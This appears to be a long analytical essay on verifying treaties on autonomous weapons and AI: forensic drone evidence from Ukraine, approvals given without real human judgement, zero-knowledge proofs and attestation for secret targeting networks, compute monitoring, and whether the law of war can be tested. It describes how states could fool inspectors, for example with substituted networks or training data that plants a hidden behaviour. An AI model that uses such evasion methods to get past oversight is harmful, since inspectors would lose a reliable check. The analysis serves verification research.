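Sealed records come from the state under suspicion, which may refuse to hand them over, but investigators can also collect evidence themselves. Kallenborn (2025) argued in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that drone wars produce a lot of evidence because so many drones crash or fail to explode. Investigators could search a recovered drone's memory for flight logs, images and video, and examine its parts to work out what it could do. If it had no means of receiving commands, that would be strong evidence that it operated without an operator.

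Kallenborn also considers the lack of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone has no autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt's warning about ordinary processors applies here too, especially to small drones.

A real case followed in July 2026, when a drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia killed three people. Kramer reported it for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. According to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), about six drones approached a petrol station on 6 July without transmitting radio signals, and recovered drones of the same type, the Molniya, had cameras and Jetson Orin modules but no antennas for contact with an operator.

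The missing antennas are persuasive, but they don't prove that the drones chose their targets, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The more important evidence came from the module in the drone that struck the city. Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted. It contained images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. Its code also showed what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack. Investigators think an operator selected a site, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picked something there to hit, such as a propane tank.

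The investigation was unusually lucky, because encryption could have hidden most of this evidence. The evidence also came from only one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed two recovered drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. A treaty body would want to examine that drone and see a record of who had handled it since the attack.

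Even a complete examination might not settle whether the attack broke a treaty. Russia could argue that a person chose the petrol station and the time, and that the drone chose only where to hit it. Ukraine could reply that choosing a petrol station does not decide whether to hit a fuel tank, a car or a customer. Forensic experts can establish how much the drone decided, but they can't identify a violation unless the treaty specifies how much is allowed.

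Kallenborn also suggests watching how drones behave. A drone that responds faster than a person could is probably acting by itself. Suppose a truck comes out of a tunnel and a drone fires 0.2 seconds later. An operator would hardly have had time to see the truck and press a button, even if signals traveled instantly between the drone and the console. To use this evidence, someone would have to record precisely when the truck appeared and when the drone fired. A state could also program the drone to wait two seconds, which would make the attack look human-controlled but sacrifice some of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive.

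The number of drones in an attack can also suggest that humans are not controlling them. If 300 drones attack at once, a state is unlikely to have 300 operators directing them. Kallenborn cautions that drones following preset GPS routes could also attack in such numbers. Drones that adapt, for example by regrouping after losses, are more suspicious. Altmann similarly suggests looking for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

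None of these signs is likely to be conclusive alone. Military drones may destroy themselves, and experts have fewer reference files for them than for commercial models. Kallenborn would combine the physical evidence with intercepted orders, training programmes and public policies. This evidence can justify demanding the sealed records. If a state has signed a treaty that requires such records and cannot produce any, that is further evidence against it.

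### Lost links and missing records

The record scheme works best when an operator stays in contact with the drone throughout an attack. In Ukraine, jamming often makes this impossible, and both sides have given more of the attack to onboard computers. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. With terminal guidance, a computer steers the drone during its final approach, so the drone can complete its attack after the operator has lost contact. Trench Art reports that terminal guidance spread widely among small explosive drones in 2025 and among larger fixed-wing ones in 2026.

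An AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the situation as "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, meaning that the computer tracks targets, helps with navigation and guides the last part of the flight. A Center for Strategic and International Studies report that discusses a December 2024 operation also found no systems on the Ukrainian battlefield that independently located, selected and engaged targets, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The Zaporizhzhia evidence, published in August 2026, suggests that this is no longer true.

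Ukraine's defence ministry has described long-range drones that an operator flies to a designated area, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). This arrangement is harder to classify because taking over targeting could mean either finding a target a person has already chosen or choosing one.

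The most extreme reported case is a Ukrainian test in mid-2024, made public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten drones cut their communications, searched an area near Chasiv Yar and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. The claim comes from the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the government has not confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* notes that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, though officials were discussing whether to relax the rule.

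| Weapon or test | What a person decides | What the onboard computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones with terminal guidance | Which target to hit | Steers to it, even if the link fails |
| Ukrainian long-range drones | Which area to enter | Takes over navigation and targeting there |
| Russian Molniya drones, according to Ukraine | Which site to attack | Picks an object at the site |
| Ukrainian test in 2024 | Which area to attack | Finds targets and attacks them |

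A sealed record would be useful for a drone with terminal guidance because it could show that the operator marked a tank before the link failed. But the final images would be lost with the drone, so the record couldn't show whether it hit the tank or a nearby truck. For the long-range drone, a record of contact could even be misleading. A person flew it for most of the journey, but that doesn't establish who chose the target.

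The 2024 test would have left almost no records to seal. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist nobody had a link to the drones or could see video from them. According to Small Wars Journal, such attacks may leave no operator logs or video, which would make violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

Altmann anticipated part of the problem. For a weapon that destroys itself, he suggests that the drone send its data to the console just before the attack, so that the console can store both hashes. This fails if jamming has already cut the link, and he lists rules for such weapons among the matters that still need work. A treaty could forbid a drone to attack unless it had received a signed command for that target and sent back a receipt, and a checkpoint on board could enforce this. A drone that lost its link before receiving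 the command would have to turn back or crash harmlessly. Armies would resist this requirement because they most want autonomy when the link is lost.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a way to enforce rules on a military system while it is out of contact. Someone approves a mission plan before launch, and the system carries some of the plan's rules on board. It checks each manoeuvre against them, blocks any that break them, and returns a record of its decisions when it reconnects. The paper's example is a fictional rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. An explosive drone would usually have no chance to reconnect and return its record. The rules could also confine a drone to an area without requiring a person to choose each target, so complying with them would not necessarily satisfy a ban.

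A state might also use unregistered drones with no recording devices. Gubrud answers that sealed records would be only part of the system, alongside inspections of factories and bases and the work of intelligence agencies, which he expected to notice any large programme. Altmann adds witness statements, internet searches and observers at military exercises. These sources might well reveal a programme to build 10,000 unregistered drones but could easily miss ten used on one afternoon, as the two-year gap between the Ukrainian test and the first public reports of it suggests.

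### Approval without judgement

An operator who approves every suggestion within two seconds would pass both checks, even though the computer is effectively choosing the targets. When the computer puts a box around a vehicle and the operator presses a button, the checkpoint accepts a genuine command from a person, and the hashes match.

Gubrud and Altmann saw this difficulty in the US Defense Department's rules, which required a human operator to "select" targets for semi-autonomous weapons. It was unclear whether the operator had to move a cursor over the target or could just say "Go" when the computer offered only one. They propose a much stricter standard. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the likely harm, without relying on the machine's assessment or on data it has already processed. Without enough information, the commander must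 hold fire. When several targets are possible, the operator should have to take one deliberate action to select a target and another to attack it.

Taken literally, this would rule out much current practice. The operator of the example drone sees compressed video that software may have sharpened, and the computer's box draws attention to some objects and away from others. A treaty could require the console to show the original picture first, without the box, but the operator would still see only what the camera was pointing at. If the computer controls the camera, it partly determines which vehicles the operator considers.

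*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) also argues that having a person somewhere in the chain is not enough. It proposes four requirements for the system's design. People must be able to reject the AI's output without disrupting their work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Unclear or especially serious cases must go to someone more senior. The AI's output must not be able to trigger force directly. An inspector could check most of this from the console's design, and a checkpoint would meet the last requirement. But providing a way to reject the AI's output doesn't ensure that people will use it.

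Sealed records could provide some evidence of how operators behave by showing how long the operator looked at each target and what was on the screen. An inspector could reasonably doubt an approval that took half a second, but a longer delay would prove little, because an operator can stare at a screen for a minute without questioning the computer's suggestion.

The rate of approval might be more informative. Suppose 5% of the computer's suggestions are wrong, and an attentive operator catches every mistake. The chance that the operator would approve 100 suggestions in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so an unbroken run of approvals would be good evidence that the operator was not really judging. But if only 0.1% of suggestions were wrong, the same operator would approve all 100 about 90% of the time. The inspector would therefore need to know the network's error rate, which requires testing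 the network, and checking human control was meant to make that unnecessary.

The scheme that Gubrud and Altmann described would not even provide the approval rate, because it seals a record only when an operator orders an attack and so omits the suggestions that the operator rejected. A treaty could require records of every suggestion, but this would give the treaty body far more information about how an army fights. Inspectors could also test operators in exercises by mixing deliberately wrong suggestions with real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the operators catch. However, operators who knew that inspectors were watching would probably be more careful than they would be after ten hours at the front.

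The right amount of human judgement also depends on the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) doubt that one rule for human control can suit both a weapon that searches for targets in a populated town and a system that shoots down incoming rockets. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt the rocket defence when lives are at stake and nobody could react in time, provided that a person supervises it. Even then, the system should wait for a human decision as long as it safely can. The treaty body would also need records of these engagements to check that there had been no time for a human decision.

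For other weapons, Gubrud and Altmann would rely on personal responsibility where the technical evidence is insufficient. They would not let a commander or operator blame the limits of the equipment for an unlawful attack. An operator who approved a strike on a bus after one second would have to explain the decision, and the sealed video would show what had been on the screen. That could make operators more careful, but only if their state was willing to hand over the video and punish them.

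## The case for proving compliance without showing the model

To judge whether operators really check a targeting network's suggestions, an inspector needs to know how often the network is wrong. The state may refuse to let her test it, and if the state only reports the results, she can't be sure they came from the right network. The state can use cryptography to prove that a particular network got a particular score on a test without showing the network to anyone.

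The legal argument for such proofs comes from work on civilian decisions such as tax audits. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. A tax office that published its rule for choosing returns to audit would help tax cheats avoid being audited. A taxpayer who read the rule still couldn't tell whether the office had followed it in her case or an official had singled her out.

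Under the alternative Kroll and colleagues propose, the tax office first publishes a commitment to its rule, which is a short code that fixes the rule without revealing it. With each later decision, it supplies a proof that applying the committed rule to the taxpayer's return gives that result. The taxpayer sees neither the rule nor anyone else's return. Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity, meaning that officials decided every case by rules they had fixed beforehand and applied consistently. They acknowledge that the rules may still be bad.

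These proofs were intended to support later review by courts and regulators, who can usually demand more evidence. A treaty body has much less power over a state, so the proof might be the only evidence it gets.

### Testing a network that nobody else sees

For the drone's targeting network, a test of this kind could run as follows:

1. The treaty parties agree on a test. The network will examine 2,000 photographs of ambulances, and it passes if it selects none of them as a target.
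2. The state publishes a commitment c = H(W, r), where H is a hash function, W is the network's weights and r is a long random number.
3. Only then does the treaty body draw the 2,000 photographs at random from a much larger collection.
4. The state runs the network on them and announces the score.
5. The state publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows some W and r for which H(W, r) = c, and that the agreed test program, given W and these photographs, produces this score.
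6. Anyone can run a checking program that accepts or rejects the proof.

If the state saw the photographs before committing, it could train a network to pass on exactly those. The random number r is needed because anyone who already has a file can recognise it by its hash. Without r, a rival could hash every publicly available network and discover that the drone used one of them.

Step 5 rules out the substituted answers that defeated some auditors in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, because the proof links the result to both the photograph and the committed weights.

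### Why the proof is convincing

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves. This is possible even for a calculation involving millions of secret weights, and the main idea requires only school algebra.

The state's computer records every intermediate number in the calculation, and each step has to satisfy an equation. In the two-unit network, for example, the first unit adds x1 and x2, so the recorded sum minus x1 minus x2 must be zero. Call this difference the step's error. For functions such as relu, the proof shows that each recorded input and output appear together in a table of permitted pairs. If there are 1,000 equations, the state is claiming that 1,000 errors, e1 to e1000, are all zero. Checking them one by one would take as long as repeating the calculation and would expose the weights. The proof system combines them into one polynomial instead:

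E(t) = e1 + e2·t + e3·t² + … + e1000·t^999

If every error is zero, E(t) is zero for every t, but if even one error is not zero, E(t) can be zero for at most 999 values of t. So the checker picks one t at random from a large set of numbers and checks whether E(t) is zero. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system in which this set has about 2^124 members, so a false claim about 1,000 steps would pass with a probability below 10^−34.

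The state first commits to all its numbers with hashes, so that it can't adjust them after it learns t. Further checks of the same kind confirm the value of E(t) without revealing the individual numbers. The state also mixes random numbers into its polynomials, so that the few values the checker sees carry no information about the network. The proof program can derive t from a hash of the commitments, so the inspector needn't be present, and other governments can check the same proof years later.

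In principle the state could still get lucky, but a mistake in the checking program is a far more realistic danger. Anthropic reduced this danger for FlashProve, a system it introduced on 2 November 2026, by having the protocol's security proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But according to Solberg, the programs that carry out the protocol have only had ordinary testing. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic also made the software open source, so a suspicious government could read the checking program or write its own.

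### Trusting a chip instead

Attestation replaces the mathematics with trusted hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains the method for a funding agency that wants to keep its scoring model secret from applicants. A processor sets aside a region of memory that even the computer's owner cannot normally read or alter. It hashes the software loaded there, then uses a key built into the chip to sign the hash together with a fresh random number from the auditor. The auditor checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the hash matches the approved software, and that the random number is the one she sent. Without this last check, the agency could reuse an old signed hash.

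For the drone, the chip would load the network and the photographs, run the test and sign a record of the network's hash and score. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, which also requires the state to see the photographs. The state can then train its next network on them. With attestation, the photographs can stay secret inside the protected memory, so the treaty body could use them again.

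Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to leaks. Since American companies design most of the leading AI chips, Russia or China might suspect that the US government could obtain a key and forge a result.

The state under inspection might also attack the chip. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, quotes Nvidia's H100 documentation, which excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the chip's protection. A bank that rents computers from a cloud company may accept this, because the cloud company has little reason to take its own chips apart. A state that wanted to fake a test would have the chip, a laboratory and a strong motive. The parties could instead run the test on a machine they chose at random from a shop and guarded together, but the state would then have to bring its secret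 weights into a room with foreign inspectors.

### What the state has proved

If the network selects none of the 2,000 ambulances and the proof is valid, the inspector can be sure of some of the things she wanted to know.

| Claim | Has the state proved it? |
|---|---|
| It fixed the network before it saw the photographs | Yes |
| This network produced these answers | Yes |
| It selected none of the 2,000 ambulances | Yes |
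| The test is a good measure of what the treaty requires | No |
| The state has no other targeting network | No |
| The drones carry the network that passed | No |

The biggest weakness is the quality of the test. A network that wrongly selected 0.15% of ambulances would have a 5% chance of passing (0.9985^2000 ≈ 0.05). The inspector can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, but only for photographs like those in the collection. A network trained to react to a pattern of lights could still pass with a valid proof.

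Someone also has to decide which photographs show ambulances. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) looks at checks that depend on an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. It cites earlier results that limit how short such checks can be, even without a need for privacy. The parties can agree on the ambulance labels once, before the test, but they couldn't settle in advance a judgement that depends on the circumstances of each attack.

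The test could be more demanding than a set of photographs. The agreed program could read the weights and use gradients to search for an ambulance that the network would select, and the state would prove that the search had failed. The inspector would then have some of the benefit of white-box access without seeing the weights. But an auditor with the weights can notice something odd and try a new test that afternoon, whereas the inspector would need the state to agree to each new test and run it.

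To connect the result to actual drones, an inspector could plug a sealed reader into a drone's memory. The state would enter r, the reader would compute H(W, r), and a light would show whether the output matched c. As sceptics of software inspection point out, the state could still change the network after the inspector left. It could also keep a second network that it never committed to, which no proof about the first could rule out.

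The same method could work after an attack. If the state has already sealed a hash of the drone's video, it could prove that the committed network, given that video, selects the target that the missile hit. However, Song notes that such proofs show that someone holds a correct record of the computation, not which machine performed it. A state could attack using a different network, then run the approved one in a laboratory months later. The proof would succeed whenever both networks chose the same target, so the inspector would learn that the approved network would have chosen that target, but not whether it was used in the attack.

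### What a proof costs

Critics have often cited a figure from zkLLM, a proof system published in 2024. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run through the network) for a language model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days. This estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, but one pass can check all the tokens in a finished answer together.

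Proofs became much cheaper in 2026. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM on a smaller model of seven billion weights and got a proof for 1,024 tokens in 33.6 seconds. That was still 341 times as long as simply running the model. Two newer systems do better:

| System | Weights in the model | Proving speed | Time compared with running the model | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
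| zkLLM, measured in 2026 | 7 billion | 1,024 tokens in 33.6 seconds | 341 times | Yes |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, about 16 billion used per token | About 111 tokens a second | 71 to 93 times | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times | No |

The ratios are only roughly comparable, because each project chose its own hardware and its own baseline for running the model normally. The proofs also differ in scope by default, since a FlashProve proof covers only the single token that follows a passage of text, while a Sable proof covers every token of a reply. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. The start-up Attestable has announced similar speeds for a model with 31 billion weights, but noze points out that the company has not said which proof system it uses, so outsiders can't assess its security.

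Sable is more efficient, but each proof reveals a few numbers calculated from the weights, and after about 19,000 proofs an observer could work out the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's commitment is safe for at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

For a drone, proving time may no longer be much of an obstacle. The whole test takes about 10^12 multiplications (500 million per image), while Sable's 92.5-second proof covers more than 10^14. At that rate, a proof for all 2,000 photographs would take about a second. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a weapon, and more of the work in image networks consists of steps that are slow to prove. But even if the proof took 1,000 times as long, the state would have it in about 12 minutes.

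A bigger difficulty is that proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips normally use rounded decimals. With rounded decimals, the order of addition can change the answer. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A chip doing thousands of additions at once may do them in a different order each time it runs the same calculation.

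FlashProve and Sable therefore prove a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently. Solberg found that the whole-number version of a 32-billion-weight model differed from the original on the most likely next token 13.7% of the time, and scored 81.8% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. A treaty could require the state to put the whole-number version in its drones. Many small devices already run whole-number networks to save power, so this would be less of a sacrifice than it sounds.

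Song tries to avoid the problem by checking the original arithmetic, within a margin for rounding, on a random sample of the computation. This suits customers who suspect a company of secretly running a cheaper model to save money. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass every time. A state with something to hide might want to change only the answers about ambulances, rather than save computing power, and this check would miss that.

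### How warhead inspections keep secrets

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before a state dismantles it, but the measurements that would show this would also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

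*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a version that collects as little data as possible. It sends neutrons through the object. Different materials absorb neutrons of different energies, so a full spectrum would show what the warhead contains. The device counts neutrons only in certain preset time windows and never records a spectrum. Earlier work using the same approach placed a foil of unknown composition in the beam and compared each object with a "golden copy", a warhead that both sides accepted as genuine. The foil distorts both measurements in the same way, so the inspector can see whether they match but can't work out the design. The random number r serves much the same purpose in the commitment to a network.

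Both sides have to trust the device. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green for anything, and the host worries that it secretly stores the data. An AI test inside protected hardware raises the same worries. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an arrangement for data centres that resembles an information barrier. Devices on the network cables record what the computers did, but the verifier receives only signed hashes of the records. Later she picks some of the hashes at random, and the state feeds the original records into a secure computer that gives her an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

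A yes-or-no answer, such as pass or fail, conveys only one bit, and an exact score out of 2,000 conveys at most 11, while the weights of a small image network take up tens of millions of bits. But one bit can be valuable if the inspector chooses the question. If she could ask whether the network recognises a tank under a particular camouflage net, a "no" would be very useful to her country's army. The parties would therefore have to restrict the questions as well as the answers.

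The comparison with warheads is also limited, because confirming that a drone's network matches the committed one doesn't tell the inspector whether the committed network obeys the law. For a warhead, a match with the golden copy shows that the object is the same kind of warhead, which is what inspectors need to establish under a dismantlement treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while no equivalent measurement would detect an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance.

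### Monitoring chips and training runs

Agreements on the most capable general-purpose AI would need similar proofs, but inspectors would also have a chance of finding undeclared models by accounting for the chips used to train them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and the chips sit in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors couldn't use this method to find a network small enough to train on a laptop.

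*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan, which divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as the state claims, confirm that these models have the properties the agreement requires, account for everything that known data centres do, and make sure that there are no hidden ones.

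The report proposes six largely independent layers of checks, any one of which could verify compliance if it were fully developed. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff who lie. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially, because many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

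Another 2025 report, the University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance*, analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It treats verification as a political condition as well as a technical one, since states may not sign an agreement they can't check. A Lawfare article that builds on a report about international AI verification calls the task possible but not trivial. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief points to the hardest part, which is verifying the properties of the models themselves. If developers themselves find many of these properties difficult to verify, a foreign government won't be able to establish them by accounting for every chip.

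Two recent papers address some of the technical problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that captures all traffic entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips for later checking. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduces every rounding step of an AI chip in software on an ordinary processor. An inspector could then rerun a declared computation and require exactly the same answer, so a state could no longer blame a discrepancy on rounding. But she would need the model unless the rerun took place inside a secure computer.

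Power meters look like a less promising check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier who reruns the declared work on her own machines, measures the energy it uses and compares this with the data centre's meter. Any surplus might come from secret work. But the state chooses the number format and data for that work. Both affect how much energy each operation takes, and the verifier can't determine either from the meter. Measurements from four chips of the same model agreed to within 2% to 3%. Differences between chip generations and cooling systems are probably larger, which would let a state hide more work.

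Rules on training often set a threshold for the total number of calculations, such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that enforcement relies on developers' own reports. They cite a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing proof methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, and propose a way to avoid most of this cost.

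Before training starts, the developer would publish a hash that fixes the model's design, its training data and its starting weights. During training, the computers would publish hashes of their intermediate results, while devices on the network cables hashed the traffic between machines. Without this outside record, a developer could invent a consistent history of a training run that never happened. The auditor would then choose training steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove in zero knowledge that the committed design and data led to the recorded results.

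The authors estimate that a $100 million training run would cost $2 million to $10 million more, not counting the proofs themselves. They think a working prototype is about 36 months from June 2026, or mid-2029, and they expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years. These are estimates for a system nobody has built. The plan also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models (models that use only some of their weights for each token), though both are important in today's frontier systems. Anthropic is further along with proofs about models that are already trained, and its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests these could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

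Random checks are good at catching large deviations. If a developer cheated on 1% of the steps, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if it altered only 100 steps out of a million, the chance would be 3%. The developer might also be able to cheat without altering any steps, by committing to training data that includes examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour. Every proof would then be valid, unless the agreement also required proof that the data contained no such examples.

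Monitoring computing power is therefore mainly a check on scale. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or a little over two months on 16,384 chips at a typical working speed. An accurate meter could confirm that total, but it would record the same total for a model that helped terrorists build a weapon as for one that refused. Inspectors would have to test the models to tell them apart, and Baker and colleagues caution that someone must still work out whether passing a given test addresses the danger. Even rules on research are hard to check by monitoring computing power because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes, AI research needs relatively few chips.

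A drone's targeting network falls far below any such threshold. Training a compact image recogniser with 100 passes through a million photographs takes roughly 3 × 10^17 operations, which one gaming computer could do in a day. That is about a hundred million times fewer operations than training Llama 3.1 took.

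## Whether legal and ethical standards can be turned into tests

A valid proof that a network selected none of 2,000 ambulances as targets is useful only insofar as the test reflects the law. Diplomats wrote the laws of war for human commanders, who are expected to interpret words such as "feasible" and "excessive". An engineer needs a measurable property to test, and only some legal duties can be expressed as one.

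### The duties, and the review of new weapons

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if its planners should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Planners must also take precautions before and during an attack. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

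Article 36 of the same treaty applies before a weapon is used. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The state reviews its own weapon and has no duty to publish the result, even though an inspector would want to see it. The article does not bind states that have not joined the treaty, including the United States and Türkiye, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

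The scope of a review is also narrower than the wording suggests. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that reviewers consider only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. If the intended use changes, the state needs new legal advice. A drone approved for attacking tanks in open desert is therefore not approved for use in a town, even if its software is unchanged. The scope may be growing in another respect. In his EJIL: Talk! post, Sari noted that the CCW experts' broad description of autonomous weapons might bring sensors and analysis software under Article 36 because they could contribute to an attack, and that it was unclear whether the experts had intended this.

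Most of these rules govern attacks rather than objects, so it is hard to judge a weapon unlawful before it is used. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how forces may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. On that view, an inspector who examines a drone in a warehouse can seldom find the drone itself unlawful and can at most identify the conditions under which its use would be unlawful.

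### Which duties an engineer can measure

*Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and individuation, or identifying the specific person or object to be attacked. For the example drone, the camera first has to produce a usable picture of a vehicle, and the computer has to assess how reliable that picture is. Someone or something then has to decide whether the vehicle is a military objective. Finally, the missile has to hit that vehicle and not the one beside it.

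Three of the four can be tested. Engineers can check how often the camera misses a vehicle at 800 metres in rain, whether the network is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and how often the missile goes to the wrong vehicle. The legal characterisation is harder to test because it may depend on facts that the camera's image does not show.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank, which also looks like a military objective. It contrasts the tank with a bus, which becomes a military objective when an army uses it to carry soldiers and stops being one when they get off and it returns to civilian service. Earlier drafts of the experts' text limited attacks to objects that are military by nature, but later drafts dropped the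 limit. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk attacking someone wounded or surrendering.

The ICRC made both proposals to protect civilians, but they would also help inspectors a great deal. Engineers can use pictures of people to test whether a network ever selects a person, but not whether it selects only people who are lawful targets.

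| Duty | What a test could measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only tanks and similar objects | How often the network selects something else | Whether the test scenes resemble the battlefield |
| Attack civilian-type objects only while they serve a military use | Little, unless the use is visible | What the object is being used for, and whether that has ended |
| Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Whether the weapon holds fire below a set confidence | How much doubt is enough |
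| Avoid excessive civilian harm | How accurately the system predicts casualties | Whether that harm is excessive |
| Take feasible precautions | Whether the weapon checks again before firing and can abort | Whether more was feasible |
| Review new weapons | Whether a review took place and which conditions it covered | Whether its conclusion was right |

The rule on doubt comes from Article 50 of the protocol. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) bases cautious settings on this rule, so that a weapon holds fire on some lawful targets in order to attack fewer unlawful ones. An inspector could check that the drone fires only above 95% confidence. But the protocol sets no percentage, so two states could choose 80% and 99% and both claim to follow the rule.

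### Proportionality in a single strike

Suppose the drone finds an ammunition truck parked outside a house. From the time of day, its computer estimates a 40% chance that a family of five is at home. From the size of the warhead and the distance to the house, it estimates that each person at home would have a 50% chance of being killed. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.4 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.

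Engineers could test this part by comparing thousands of such estimates with what investigators later found at the sites, and they could correct the model if it predicted too few deaths.

The other half of the comparison is the military advantage. In one version, the truck is about to supply a battery that will shell a town tonight, and no other ammunition can reach the battery before morning. In another, the battery withdrew yesterday and the truck is one of 200 parked across the district. The camera shows the same picture in both cases, and the expected harm is the same, but the attack could be lawful in the first and unlawful in the second. The commander's plans and intelligence distinguish the two cases, but the drone may not have that information.

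Giving the drone that information would not complete the calculation. Written as a formula, the rule would be

expected civilian harm ≤ k × expected military advantage

and no treaty supplies k, or even a unit in which to measure the advantage. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal remarked that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would be unlikely to weigh the two sides alike. The tribunal itself later asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties. A court can apply that standard to one attack after hearing witnesses. It is not a specification for software.

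One substitute would be to put 1,000 such cases to a panel of military lawyers and score the drone by how often its decisions matched the majority's. The score would measure only agreement with the panel. If the panel split 55 to 45 on a case, the drone could be marked wrong for a decision that almost half the lawyers supported. Rival states would also have to agree on who sat on the panel.

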